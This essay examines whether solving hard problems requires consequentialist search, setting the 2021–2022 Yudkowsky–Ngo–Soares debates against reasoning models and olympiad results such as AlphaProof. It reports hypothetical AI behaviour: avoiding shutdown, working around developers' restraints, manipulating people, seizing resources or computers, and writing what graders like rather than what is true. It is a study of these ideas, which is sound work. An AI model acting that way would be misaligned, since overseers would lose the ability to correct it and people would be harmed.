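# Does solving hard problems require consequentialist thinking? The evidence from reasoning models

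## The claim of 2021–2022 and the models that test it

In AI safety research, consequentialist thinking means choosing what to do by predicting what each option would lead to. It is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, the view that only an act's outcomes make it right or wrong. In 2021 and 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that AI systems able to solve hard new problems would tend to think this way, and that a system that does so well enough is close to being dangerous. Since 2024, AI companies have built "reasoning models", language models that write out long working before they answer, and some of these have reached gold-medal scores in olympiad mathematics. People disagree about whether these results confirm the argument, refute it, or show that nobody had defined "consequentialism" precisely enough to test.

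The claim has two parts, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that solving hard new problems requires general search over plans and their outcomes, where "general" means that the search works across many domains, including ones the system never trained on. The second is that this kind of search brings dangerous agency, meaning the ability to steer events towards some outcome and a reason to get past anyone who stands in the way.

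Most of this comes from a handful of texts. Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky, questioned him on the chat service Discord on 5 and 8 September 2021 while Soares moderated, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in these talks as his main argument, since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) covers the same argument, which Rohin Shah wanted to summarise for his newsletter on AI alignment. Yudkowsky restated parts of his case in June 2022 in *AGI ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same year, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* set out why he expected a system's skills to outpace its good behaviour.

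### What search is

In one small puzzle, the player starts at the number 1 and tries to reach 11. The only moves are doubling the current number and adding 3 to it. The states are the numbers the player can reach, and the scoring rule gives 1 point for 11 and nothing for any other number.

The brute-force method is to try every sequence of moves. There are 2 sequences of one move, 4 of two and 8 of three, and exactly one of these 14 (add 3, double, add 3) ends at 11. This works, but the number of sequences grows quickly. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 sequences of up to *n* moves, which is more than two million for twenty moves.

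Working backwards takes much less searching. Since 11 is odd, doubling cannot have produced it, so the last move added 3 to 8. The 8 came from doubling 4 or adding 3 to 5. Adding 3 to 1 gives 4, which gives the path 1, 4, 8, 11.

A better scoring rule also helps. If you score each number by its distance from 11 and always take the move that lands nearer, you go to 4 rather than 2, to 8 rather than 7, and to 11 rather than 16. But the same rule fails if the target is 10. You still choose 8 over 7 because it is closer to 10, then overshoot to 11 and miss the route 1, 4, 7, 10. Tree search programs deal with this by keeping several branches open and exploring the most promising ones further.

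Someone who has seen many such puzzles can also write down the answer without searching for it. They did the searching earlier, during practice, and now only need recall. This is usually called amortised search. A reader who sees only the finished line "add 3, double, add 3" cannot tell which method produced it. Much of the dispute about reasoning models is about this same difficulty on a larger scale.

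Yudkowsky described the problems he had in mind in nearly the same terms. In his exchange with Ngo, he spoke of looking for an input that gets a high score when one function computes its result and another scores that result. In the puzzle, the input is a sequence of moves, the first function does the arithmetic, and the second checks whether the number is 11. For a plan in the real world, the input is a sequence of actions, and the first function predicts how the world would respond.

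Yudkowsky used the word "consequentialist" before the 2021 debate. A commenter under the transcript of his discussion with Ngo quoted a 2007 essay in which he equated consequentialist reasoning with "backward chaining from goal to action" and gave chimpanzees as an example. In a 1970 experiment, food was in a transparent box, the key to that box was in another transparent box, and so on through five boxes, while a second series of five led to nothing. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the correct one of two starting keys, which requires following the chain through all the boxes before opening any.

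### Why hard problems would need it

Ngo's written summary of the second conversation, with Yudkowsky's corrections, is probably the most compact version of the claim. The claim is that the ability to solve a wide range of difficult problems implies powerful search over possible solutions, and that such search is also a core skill for taking actions that greatly affect the world. Ngo wrote that the search process is general, but Yudkowsky made the important correction that it is general "by default". Yudkowsky had also objected earlier when Ngo said that an AI capable of such tasks "will need to" search in a general way, replying that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". The preamble to *AGI ruin* has the same disclaimer, that nothing in the list is about impossibility in principle.

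The claim is about what developers will find first using methods like today's machine learning. One exotic system that solved hard problems without search would not refute it, but the claim would be doubtful if ordinary methods kept producing hard new results without anything that could reasonably be called general search.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting search. He told Ngo that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour, and a book of regulations that worked as well as a planner would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". He also argued that hard problems break up into many subproblems, and that training is more likely to find one set of overlapping patterns that works for all of them than a separate trick for each. *AGI ruin* adds that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would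 cost too much, so a system that succeeds must apply its skills far beyond the situations it trained on.

Nanotechnology also gives a fair idea of how hard a problem Yudkowsky meant. He readily agreed with Ngo that AI systems already beat people at quite a few tasks without search general enough to even try taking over the world. In a write-up of his own views dated 25 September 2021, Ngo started from the observation that AIs very far from general had solved several of the field's "grand challenges". When Ngo asked what separates human-level chess from colonising galaxies, Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, and named the ability to learn new domains as one part of it. This leaves no clear line for which problems are hard enough for the claim to apply, which makes it awkward to test on olympiad questions.

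Mathematics raises a further difficulty because Yudkowsky treated part of it as a possible exception. He told Ngo that if the world needed only a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a "shallow mind" might be able to produce it. Such a system would memorise a huge stock of proof patterns through self-play and combine them with very deep search, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He also thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems might well be much easier to build without agency. He still expected the system to need an outer framework to direct its search, like that of AlphaZero, the game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. The system would not be general, and in that respect reasoning models fit the exception badly, since they begin by learning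 from text about nearly everything.

### Why the search would be dangerous

Shah's summary connects the two halves of the argument. In his summary, developers select systems for impressive results, and past some point the only way to keep improving those results is a general process that forecasts events, anticipates obstacles and searches for ways around them. Selecting for results does not determine which goals that process serves, but most goals give a system some reason to survive and gain power. Shah and Yudkowsky negotiated the wording by email, and Yudkowsky again wanted catastrophe described as happening "by default".

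Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was with driving. If you train a system to drive red cars very well, it will also be able to drive blue ones, whether you wanted that or not, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. Ngo tried to separate planning from acting by imagining a planner that only works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation and never carries it out. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said it was still "one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous planner, because anyone could feed it the real world as its hypothetical.

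Soares argued that training pushes systems towards general skill, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. That skill can serve many different goals, and he saw no comparable pressure towards the goals developers want. He also argued that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and therefore to work around the restraints its developers trained into it.

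Ngo did not accept that these things must occur together. He thought agency depended heavily on what a system was trained to do, so a system trained to answer questions could understand the world better than people do and still lack the habits of pursuing goals in it. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but found such reasoning frightening only when it served a bad goal. He also expected the shallow rules of thumb in AI systems to become gradually more sophisticated until they amounted to planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a more sudden change.

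### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary language model. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights (the network's internal numbers) to reduce its errors. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces text by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

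Developers then give the model problems whose answers they can verify, and let it write intermediate working, called the chain of thought, before it answers. Because each token is chosen partly at random, sixteen attempts at the same problem will usually all differ. A checker marks each attempt. It may compare the final number with a known answer, run a program the model wrote against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

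Reinforcement learning then makes successful attempts more probable. In one common version, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, and the update to the model's weights depends on the difference between that reward and the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The difference is +0.75 for the four successes, which makes their tokens more likely, and −0.25 for the twelve failures, which makes theirs less likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

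In its simplest form, this training rewards only the result. Nobody programs a search procedure into the model or tells it to list and compare options. If a model writes "11 is odd, so the last step must have added 3", it may be searching backward, or it may have learned that such sentences tend to precede correct answers.

After training, users can still get better answers by using more test-time compute, the computation that produces an answer. The model can write for longer, which gives it more steps of calculation and notes to refer back to. It can also make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, 64 attempts will include at least one right answer about 96% of the time, but a person or program still has to identify it.

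GPT-3, the OpenAI language model discussed in the 2021 debate, received only pretraining, without a later stage in which a checker rewarded reasoning that led to right answers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3 ran on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and that people could not simply run it at greater search depth, as they could with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero.

He expected the dangerous systems to have a setting that could be turned up to make them stronger. Test-time compute is at least superficially such a setting, so reasoning models are a much better test of the claim than GPT-3 could be. More test-time compute might deepen a search, or it might only let learned patterns run for longer.

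### Two questions and the evidence for each

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether reasoning models solve hard new problems by general search. Competition results show how difficult the problems are and, where developers disclose their method, whether the system used an explicit tree-search program, but they provide little evidence about what happens inside the network. Comparisons with older problems and published solutions help establish whether the problems were new. Experimenters can also make a puzzle steadily larger, since a sound search procedure should keep working as long as the budget lasts, while memorised patterns may fail. The most direct evidence on process comes from chains of thought and measurements inside networks, though the text a model writes need not match the computation behind its answer. Studies of human mathematicians provide a baseline, because we should not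 demand more search of a machine than of people who solve the same problems.

Test scores are nearly useless for judging whether skill at such search brings dangerous agency. It is more useful to examine the argument from skill to goals step by step, and to watch what strong models do when they can run commands, meet obstacles and exceed their instructions. When a model pushes past an obstacle on a task someone gave it, that is some evidence of dangerous agency, but it falls well short of showing that the model carries a goal from one task to the next.

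Proponents and critics have read the same results in opposite ways on both questions, partly because "consequentialism" can refer to the plan, the process that made it, the conduct of the system or a standing goal. Ngo anticipated this problem before reasoning models existed. In a discussion that Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce, he had asked for impressive advance predictions. Yudkowsky objected that this was the wrong standard for an abstract idea, and compared it to asking Newton to prove the power of calculus by producing some valuable object made with it. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky's abstraction might not be well enough defined to yield predictions, and that he wanted them to tell a crisp concept from an evocative metaphor.

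## What consequentialism was taken to mean, and what each meaning predicts

The best way to judge Ngo's doubt about the concept is to look at how people used the word in the transcripts, where it had four meanings. In the output sense, consequentialism describes a plan that would bring about a chosen outcome, however the plan was produced. In the mechanism sense, it describes a process that generates options, predicts their results and scores them. In the behaviour sense, it describes a system that, seen from outside, keeps reaching the same target despite obstacles. In the motive sense, it describes a system with a standing goal that it pursues across tasks, whatever anyone asked it to do.

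A system can have some of these properties without the others. A chess program compares moves by where they lead, and it keeps reaching checkmate however its opponent plays, but it has no goals once the game is over. A photocopier that copies instructions for curing cancer has produced a plan that works, but it has none of the other three properties.

### Where each meaning appears

The mechanism sense comes up early in the first conversation, on 5 September 2021. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if problems he took to be searches for high-scoring inputs turned out to be something else. This was the closest he came in these talks to saying what would prove him wrong. He described search in terms of a result function and a scoring function because his usual terms had confused people. Three days later he added that learners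 tend to treat the first crisp, formal version they meet as the only real one, like inventors of perpetual motion machines who think the laws of thermodynamics apply only to the engines in their physics textbook.

If that warning is right, checking whether a system contains a program that lists and scores options can't settle the matter. Ngo gave the example that he might write a poem line by line, planning only a few words ahead and considering only a couple of possibilities, and still end up with something highly optimised. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that the danger comes from the search being strong and effective, whatever its details. A reasoning model also writes its working a little at a time, so to decide whether it searches, we first have to decide whether a poet working this way does.

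The cat example falls between mechanism and behaviour. Ngo suggested that a cat's consequentialism happens somewhere between the visual cortex, which recognises the mouse, and the motor cortex, which moves the limbs. Yudkowsky preferred to call the whole cat "a baby consequentialist", because it catches the mouse even when the surroundings vary. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans across many domains. In his account, when a cat misses a mouse, many small parts of its brain change slightly, and next time the cat just looks up the changed patterns. These patterns all direct the cat towards the mouse because earlier hits and misses shaped them. He admitted that this makes it hard to find a cat's consequentialism by looking for brain regions that are searching at that moment, and warned that someone could inspect every neuron and miss it.

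Reinforcement learning does something similar to a reasoning model. If training did all the searching and the model only looks up patterns when it answers, the model is consequentialist in the way the cat is, but not in the mechanism sense. In 2022, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed a similar question about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Alexander suggested that GPT-2's goal was to imitate text, which it does very consistently. Yudkowsky thought GPT-2 probably did not check possible ways to reach a preferred outcome, though he stressed that nobody knew what went on inside it. He was more willing to call the training process that created it consequentialist.

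The output sense does not depend on mechanism. Yudkowsky explained it with the outcome pump, an imaginary time machine that selects futures in which a certain thing has happened. He told Ngo that his own idea of optimisation only became clear to him when he wrote an unpublished story about time travel in a world that had to stay consistent. In the story, the time loop ends up killing the people who built the machine, because otherwise they would have stopped the journey or closed the loop too soon, yet nothing in the loop thinks or wants anything. He later asked people to imagine a broken time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Such a machine would be stronger than a superintelligence, since it could pick the winning ticket in a truly random lottery.

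Yudkowsky stated the output sense most directly on 8 September. Ngo had asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, and Yudkowsky answered that the word applies to "the work you're trying to do", not to whatever system does it. Soares expanded on this in notes four days later, imagining a start-up plan that makes the company's owner rich almost every time someone follows it. To work that reliably, the plan would need instructions for recognising competitors, finding their weak points and recovering from setbacks. Soares thought such a plan would be scary even if nothing like an agent had produced it.

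The standard example of the behaviour sense is a blender. Yudkowsky told Alexander that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having a goal of blending them. He would think differently about one that, in several different houses, spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, and broke into the fruit drawer to blend the apples there. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, turned this into a definition. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles. He made no claim about the AI's internals. Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree, and a chess program already does it to some extent, because winning however you move means steering the board towards your defeat.

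Yudkowsky mixed these senses when he judged AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by both its mechanism and how much of the world that mechanism covers. He told Alexander that systems like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search is such a large part of them, and that GPT-2 is far less so. But he also called AlphaGo a weak consequentialist because it is consequentialist only about Go.

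Ngo's use of the word was closest to the motive sense. In his summary of the second talk, he defined consequentialism as problem-solving skills plus the use of those skills to choose actions that achieve goals. By agency he meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over a long time. Yudkowsky distrusted this approach because he thought it led people to imagine a deep difference between systems that care and systems that don't. In his emails about the newsletter summary, he told Shah that if people got hung up on the word "agent", he would ask them to do without it. Soares came closer to the motive sense in his 2023 essay, where he added that an AI may pursue a target other than the one its developers trained it on. His example is that human wants reliably led to having descendants until people invented birth control.

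The 2021 disagreement was therefore partly about terminology. The two sides also disagreed about whether a system with one of these properties will usually have the others.

### Red cars, blue cars and Ngo's reply

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars was an argument about what training produces. You can try to build a driver that refuses to drive blue cars, but you shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce an excellent driver of red cars that can't drive blue ones.

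Yudkowsky thought hard thinking was like this too. People did not evolve to prove theorems. They do it by reusing skills that once served for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, so he found it plausible that skill at theorem-proving would carry over to handaxes and to manipulating people. He also pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. In a debate with him, the economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI would need separate training in many domains. GPT-3, which learned many tasks from one kind of training, turned out to be even more general than Yudkowsky had claimed then.

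In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave Shah a more detailed story. Suppose developers scaled up something like DeepMind's MuZero and trained it on every video game, large amounts of text and images, computer puzzles and simple robot tasks. To play *Super Mario Bros.*, its plans would have to take account of the Goombas, the small enemies that walk across the screen. Later it might work out that some of its problems involve the people who wrote the text, and start making plans that take account of them. Yudkowsky thought manipulating people would grow directly out of dealing with Goombas, though people are much more complicated. Shah agreed that this would happen eventually but was less sure it would happen so quickly.

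Ngo thought the bundling came from human history. Humans evolved by surviving in harsh surroundings, and their genomes are too small to pass on most of what their parents knew, so every child has to learn it again. Both facts favour creatures that act energetically and adapt to anything. A neural network that learns to solve maths problems faces neither pressure, and Yudkowsky accepted both differences. Ngo therefore expected such a network to become very good at understanding things well before it became good at seizing power. He also thought that people lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind must both see and hear.

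Ngo also thought that an AI might reason powerfully for a few hours and then lose track of what it was doing. If developers train it on experiments that last a day or so, it never needs a long memory and may never acquire one. Yudkowsky doubted this. As he recalled, researchers had trained the Transformer-XL model on stretches of about 380 tokens and found that it could handle about 4,000, and he would not have been surprised by another factor of ten.

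Neither of them could prove much from the systems of 2021, but Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence for his side because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He would have been "significantly less optimistic" if language models could not learn to reason until developers had trained them to perform tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments. Reasoning models fall somewhere between these two cases. Their strongest results depend on reinforcement learning, but a large set of maths problems with an answer checker is very different from a complex environment in which a system has to act.

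They also discussed how to tell shallow skill from deep skill. Yudkowsky suggested giving the system an example mildly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown that calculating 27 × 18 and finding the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres are closely related skills, though he said it would have been natural to expect that a language model might learn the first without the second. This is a usable test of the mechanism sense, but whenever a model passes, people can still argue about whether the example was far enough outside its training data.

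### What Yudkowsky said about mathematics

Almost all of Yudkowsky's remarks on mathematics come from the 5 September conversation, where Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo imagined one system that sets problems and another that solves them. The solver would become far better than any human but have no goals about the real world. Ngo thought mathematics depended more on pattern recognition than running a company does, since a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

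Yudkowsky replied that "human math is very much about goals", because people set out to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But a mathematician who sets out to show that some number is even, as a step in a longer proof, will drop that aim as soon as it has served its purpose. So the remark supports the view that mathematics involves means and ends, but it provides no evidence of a standing goal.

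He allowed that developers might build a mathematician that worked more like GPT-3 in its inscrutable parts, but he said it would still need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a separate tree-search program uses those estimates to decide which lines to explore further. In a theorem prover, the moves would be steps in a proof. He thought this framework could be powerful enough without being reflective, so a superhuman prover of formal theorems might not be agentic.

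The theorem he had in mind for his "shallow mind" was the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* where *a* + *b* = *c*. (He added "if you think it hasn't already been proven", because mathematicians disagree about a claimed proof.)

Yudkowsky also expected mathematical skill to become dangerous more slowly than other skills. He told Ngo that the likely successors of current systems would be extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world if they became sufficiently superhuman at almost any task, though how fast this happened would depend on the task. With theorem-proving, it would plausibly happen at a higher level of skill, especially if the design kept pattern recognition separate from search, but he warned that this was not a general recipe for safety. He thought an AI at "village idiot" level, trained only on domains like mathematics,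 could probably produce some outputs without destroying the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Science seemed a harder case to him, because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is already a search over the consequences of actions, because it means looking for a set-up whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

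Together, these remarks make an olympiad medal a weak test of the part of his argument about danger. A model that wins a gold medal and then behaves well is roughly what he would have expected from a mathematician of modest strength. But his more hopeful remarks were about systems that produce formal proofs, and he did not extend them to models that learn from human text. When he discussed the idea of saving the world with a system that only predicts text, he objected that predicting text about deep reasoning would require fully general abilities anyway.

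Yudkowsky's doubts about language models are easier to compare with what happened. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making the same kind of network bigger, would not be enough for true AGI, and he thought GPT-3's training had not reached what he called sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns. On 8 September he said much the same about superintelligence, but added that he could be wrong. In a later discussion, when Ngo asked about GPT-3's shallow pattern-memorisation, Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a rival view, which he associated with Dario Amodei and thought was close to the view of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

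Reasoning models are still large layered networks, but their developers also reward them for reaching correct answers after long chains of reasoning. A defender of Yudkowsky can say that this is the missing ingredient, since it trains the network on whole chains of problem-solving. A critic can say that the ingredient turned out to be rather simple, and that Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to differ more from GPT-3 than these models do. I think the defender is right about Yudkowsky's literal claim, which was about stacking layers alone, but the critic has a fair point about how a reader in 2021 would have understood it.

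Yudkowsky's point about search depth has proved more accurate. When Ngo asked what "cranking up" an AGI meant, Yudkowsky said it meant "running it with larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs". A for loop repeats a piece of code a set number of times, so a larger bound lets MuZero examine more possible futures before it moves. He was right to expect stronger systems to have a setting like this, but he seems not to have expected language models to acquire one as directly as they did with test-time compute.

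### What a gold medal can show

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest of six problems over two days. The table shows how much we would learn about the claim that hard problems require consequentialism, in each sense of the word, if a model won a gold medal there by writing proofs in ordinary prose, with no tree-search program around it.

| Sense | What the medal would confirm | What would refute the claim | Can anyone test it? |
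|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Only that the model wrote correct proofs, which the score already records | Nothing, if every successful output counts as consequentialist | Not as a general claim, though people can test whether a particular plan still works when circumstances change |
| Mechanism | Nothing on its own, because either search or learned patterns could produce the proofs | Repeated success on hard new problems by a model that does not generate and compare options, in its text or inside its network | Yes, with difficulty, by using unfamiliar problems, larger puzzles, chains of thought and measurements inside the network |
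| Behaviour | Some persistence within a problem, if the model recovers from failed attempts | Reliable success on long, difficult tasks by a model that gives up or drifts whenever something blocks it | Yes, by changing the starting point and adding obstacles |
| Motive | Nothing, because the organisers choose every target | Models that solve the hardest problems and pursue no goal of their own from one task to the next | Partly, since finding such a goal would be strong evidence but failing to find one would not prove its absence |

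The medal bears most directly on Yudkowsky's remark that a GPT-like mathematician would need an outer framework to direct its search, which is a narrower claim than any row of the table. A model that wins gold without such a framework is evidence against the remark, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the developers ran the model. If they ran many attempts in parallel and used another program to pick the best, a defender could call that program an outer framework. If the model wrote a single chain of thought from beginning to end, a defender could only argue that training had put the framework inside the network, which might be true but can't be established from the medal alone.

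The cat example makes the prediction in the mechanism row hard to test. Suppose researchers looked inside a model and found that it had solved a hard problem purely by looking up patterns, without comparing options. I would count that against the claim that hard problems require search. Yudkowsky could answer that the patterns all led towards correct proofs because training had selected them for doing so, just as the cat's reflexes all help it catch the mouse. He would then be defending a different claim, that any capable system must come from a process that selects for results. Nobody in this dispute denies that, and reinforcement learning selects for results by design.

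An olympiad problem is an undemanding test of consequentialism in the behaviour sense. A proof attempt may run into a dead end, but the question and the rules stay the same for the whole session, and nobody obstructs the solver. Soares's 2023 essay is about long tasks in a large and surprising world, such as new engineering projects, where plans keep going wrong for reasons the planner could not have foreseen. A model could be excellent at olympiad problems and still be poor at these tasks.

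### Whether the output sense is true by definition

Yudkowsky and Soares came close to saying that planning is consequentialist by definition. When Ngo asked about a non-consequentialist planning system, Yudkowsky compared it to "nonwet water". He said that someone who proposed plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes would end up lying on the ground and twitching at random, because preferring any other outcome to that one is already a preference among outcomes.

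Soares gave a small example of the same idea in his notes on the conversation. A plan that tells you to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples, and then the 2 apples for 4 oranges, leaves you with one fewer orange than you started with. A plan that achieves something difficult has to avoid this kind of waste, and its steps must pull in the same direction. Soares thought that calling a plan consequentialist was just another way of saying this about it. He compared it to drawing a map of a maze, which will be right only to the extent that the walls you draw depend on the walls that are there. He said that this was "supposed to feel like a fairly tautological claim". In 2023 he also called the link between wanting and success at long tasks "almost tautological".

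I think the charge is correct but limited. If every plan that works is consequentialist because it works, then nothing reasoning models do can be evidence for or against the claim. Neither side should therefore cite medals as evidence about the output sense.

The reply is that a definition can still draw attention to a real danger. If an AI designs a dangerous piece of biology, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email, because the danger lies in what the sequence does. Yudkowsky made a more general version of this point in his exchange with Ngo about calculus. He compared consequentialism to probability theory, which never had to predict a new planet the way Newton's theory of gravity predicted Neptune. Yudkowsky thought the right question about such an abstraction is how we know that some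 actual system comes close to it.

That reply is reasonable, but it brings back the empirical question of which tasks are hard enough for the danger to appear. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that the danger is in the task, using the example of curing cancer. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources. Most ways of doing that would be bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan chosen only for its effectiveness is unlikely to respect them. In this argument, the danger comes entirely from the difficulty of finding a good plan in an enormous list, and no agent is involved.

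In a comment below the conversation, Ngo responded by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy. So something other than the argument's structure must determine where the danger begins.

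One commenter suggested that whether a safe system could do a task depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is difficult but isolated, whereas founding a large company is difficult and involves the world at every step. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half that level or ten times it. Other commenters thought that a sufficiently powerful system would be unsafe even at chess, since it might drug the grandmaster it was playing or seize more computers to be sure of winning. Ngo agreed that such a system would play better, but answered that a system does not need to be that powerful to play chess very well, so training for chess gives little reason to expect one.

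An olympiad proof is about as isolated from the world as a task can be, because its validity does not depend on what anyone does next. Yudkowsky described a plan as a "path through time", which hardly fits a proof. Getting a proof accepted is less isolated. On 8 September, Yudkowsky pointed out that if you select plans because people approve of them, you are still selecting for an outcome in the world, which is that people press "approve". A model trained on rewards from a human grader, or from another model acting as one, could in principle learn to write what graders like instead of what is true. A program that checks formal proofs step by step leaves much less room for that.

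## Olympiad results from tree-search provers and from models that reason in prose

An AI system first reached medal standard at the IMO by writing formal proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems in July 2024, earning 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold by writing their proofs in ordinary prose, apparently without an outer framework like the one that directed AlphaProof's search. The change matters because Yudkowsky expected a mathematician built like GPT-3 to need such a framework.

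### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 search

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. The position is a partial proof in Lean and the goals still to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that carries out one step of reasoning. Lean rejects illegal tactics and returns the new position after a legal one. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by the AlphaProof developer Julian Schrittwieser, mentions that the game differs from chess in an important way because some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which the prover has to finish.

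Suppose the goal is to show that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The induction tactic replaces this with two goals. The first is the case *n* = 1, which only requires 1 = 1². The second is to prove the result for *n* + 1 assuming it holds for *n*, which comes down to *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². The proof needs both goals, so AlphaProof scores a split like this by its hardest part.

As *alphaproof and the imo* explains, the core of AlphaProof is AlphaZero, whose network guides a procedure known as Monte Carlo tree search. This search repeatedly goes to the move with the highest value of

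*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the lines already explored from that move, and *P* is the probability the network initially gave the move. *N* is the number of tries so far across all moves from the position, *n* is the number of tries of this move, and the constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often.

For example, with *c* = 1, the search might have tried induction 15 times from a position and rewriting the equation once. Induction has *P* = 0.6 and an average result of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.35. Rewriting has *P* = 0.1 and a result of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.5. The search therefore tries rewriting next, even though the network rated it one-sixth as likely to help.

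This is consequentialism in the mechanism sense, and it is visible without looking inside the network. The program generates tactics, Lean computes what each one leads to, and the network scores the results. AlphaProof has an advantage over a planner in the real world, because Lean always computes the result of a tactic correctly.

To train the system, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and every proof it found went back into training the network. This loop continued during the contest. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated variations, learned from the ones it could prove, and returned to the original. In the Lean community's online chat, Rute (2024) relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The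 system might first try a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit.

AlphaProof therefore used both search and amortised search on a single problem. Its network changed as it worked, so by the third day it might have immediately suggested a tactic that took a long search to find on the first.

AlphaGeometry 2 divides the work in a similar way. A language model suggests points or lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, derives the consequences. Several search trees run in parallel and share results. On the 2024 Olympiad's geometry problem, the system added a point that formed a right angle with two existing points, creating the similar triangles needed for the proof. It finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

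The two systems had advantages that contestants don't get. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, though they solved one within minutes, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved the problem that the fewest contestants solved (five out of 609), but it failed on both combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things.

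AlphaProof is close to the "shallow mind" that Yudkowsky thought might prove a difficult theorem without being dangerous. It learned by practising on formal statements, searches deeply, and can only prove things in Lean. Its silver medal is therefore consistent with his argument, and we can't learn from it whether a system could get the same result without the search.

### Gold medals in prose

DeepMind had also tested a version of Gemini on the 2024 problems that reasons in natural language, but reported only that the results "showed great promise". In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that models of this kind had scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold, by solving every problem except the sixth. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in The Independent, said the company had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet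 access. Google's model also worked from the official wording and finished within the time limit. The programmer Simon Willison thought this was much more impressive than the 2024 result, because a single model had solved the problems in the allotted time without anyone translating them first.

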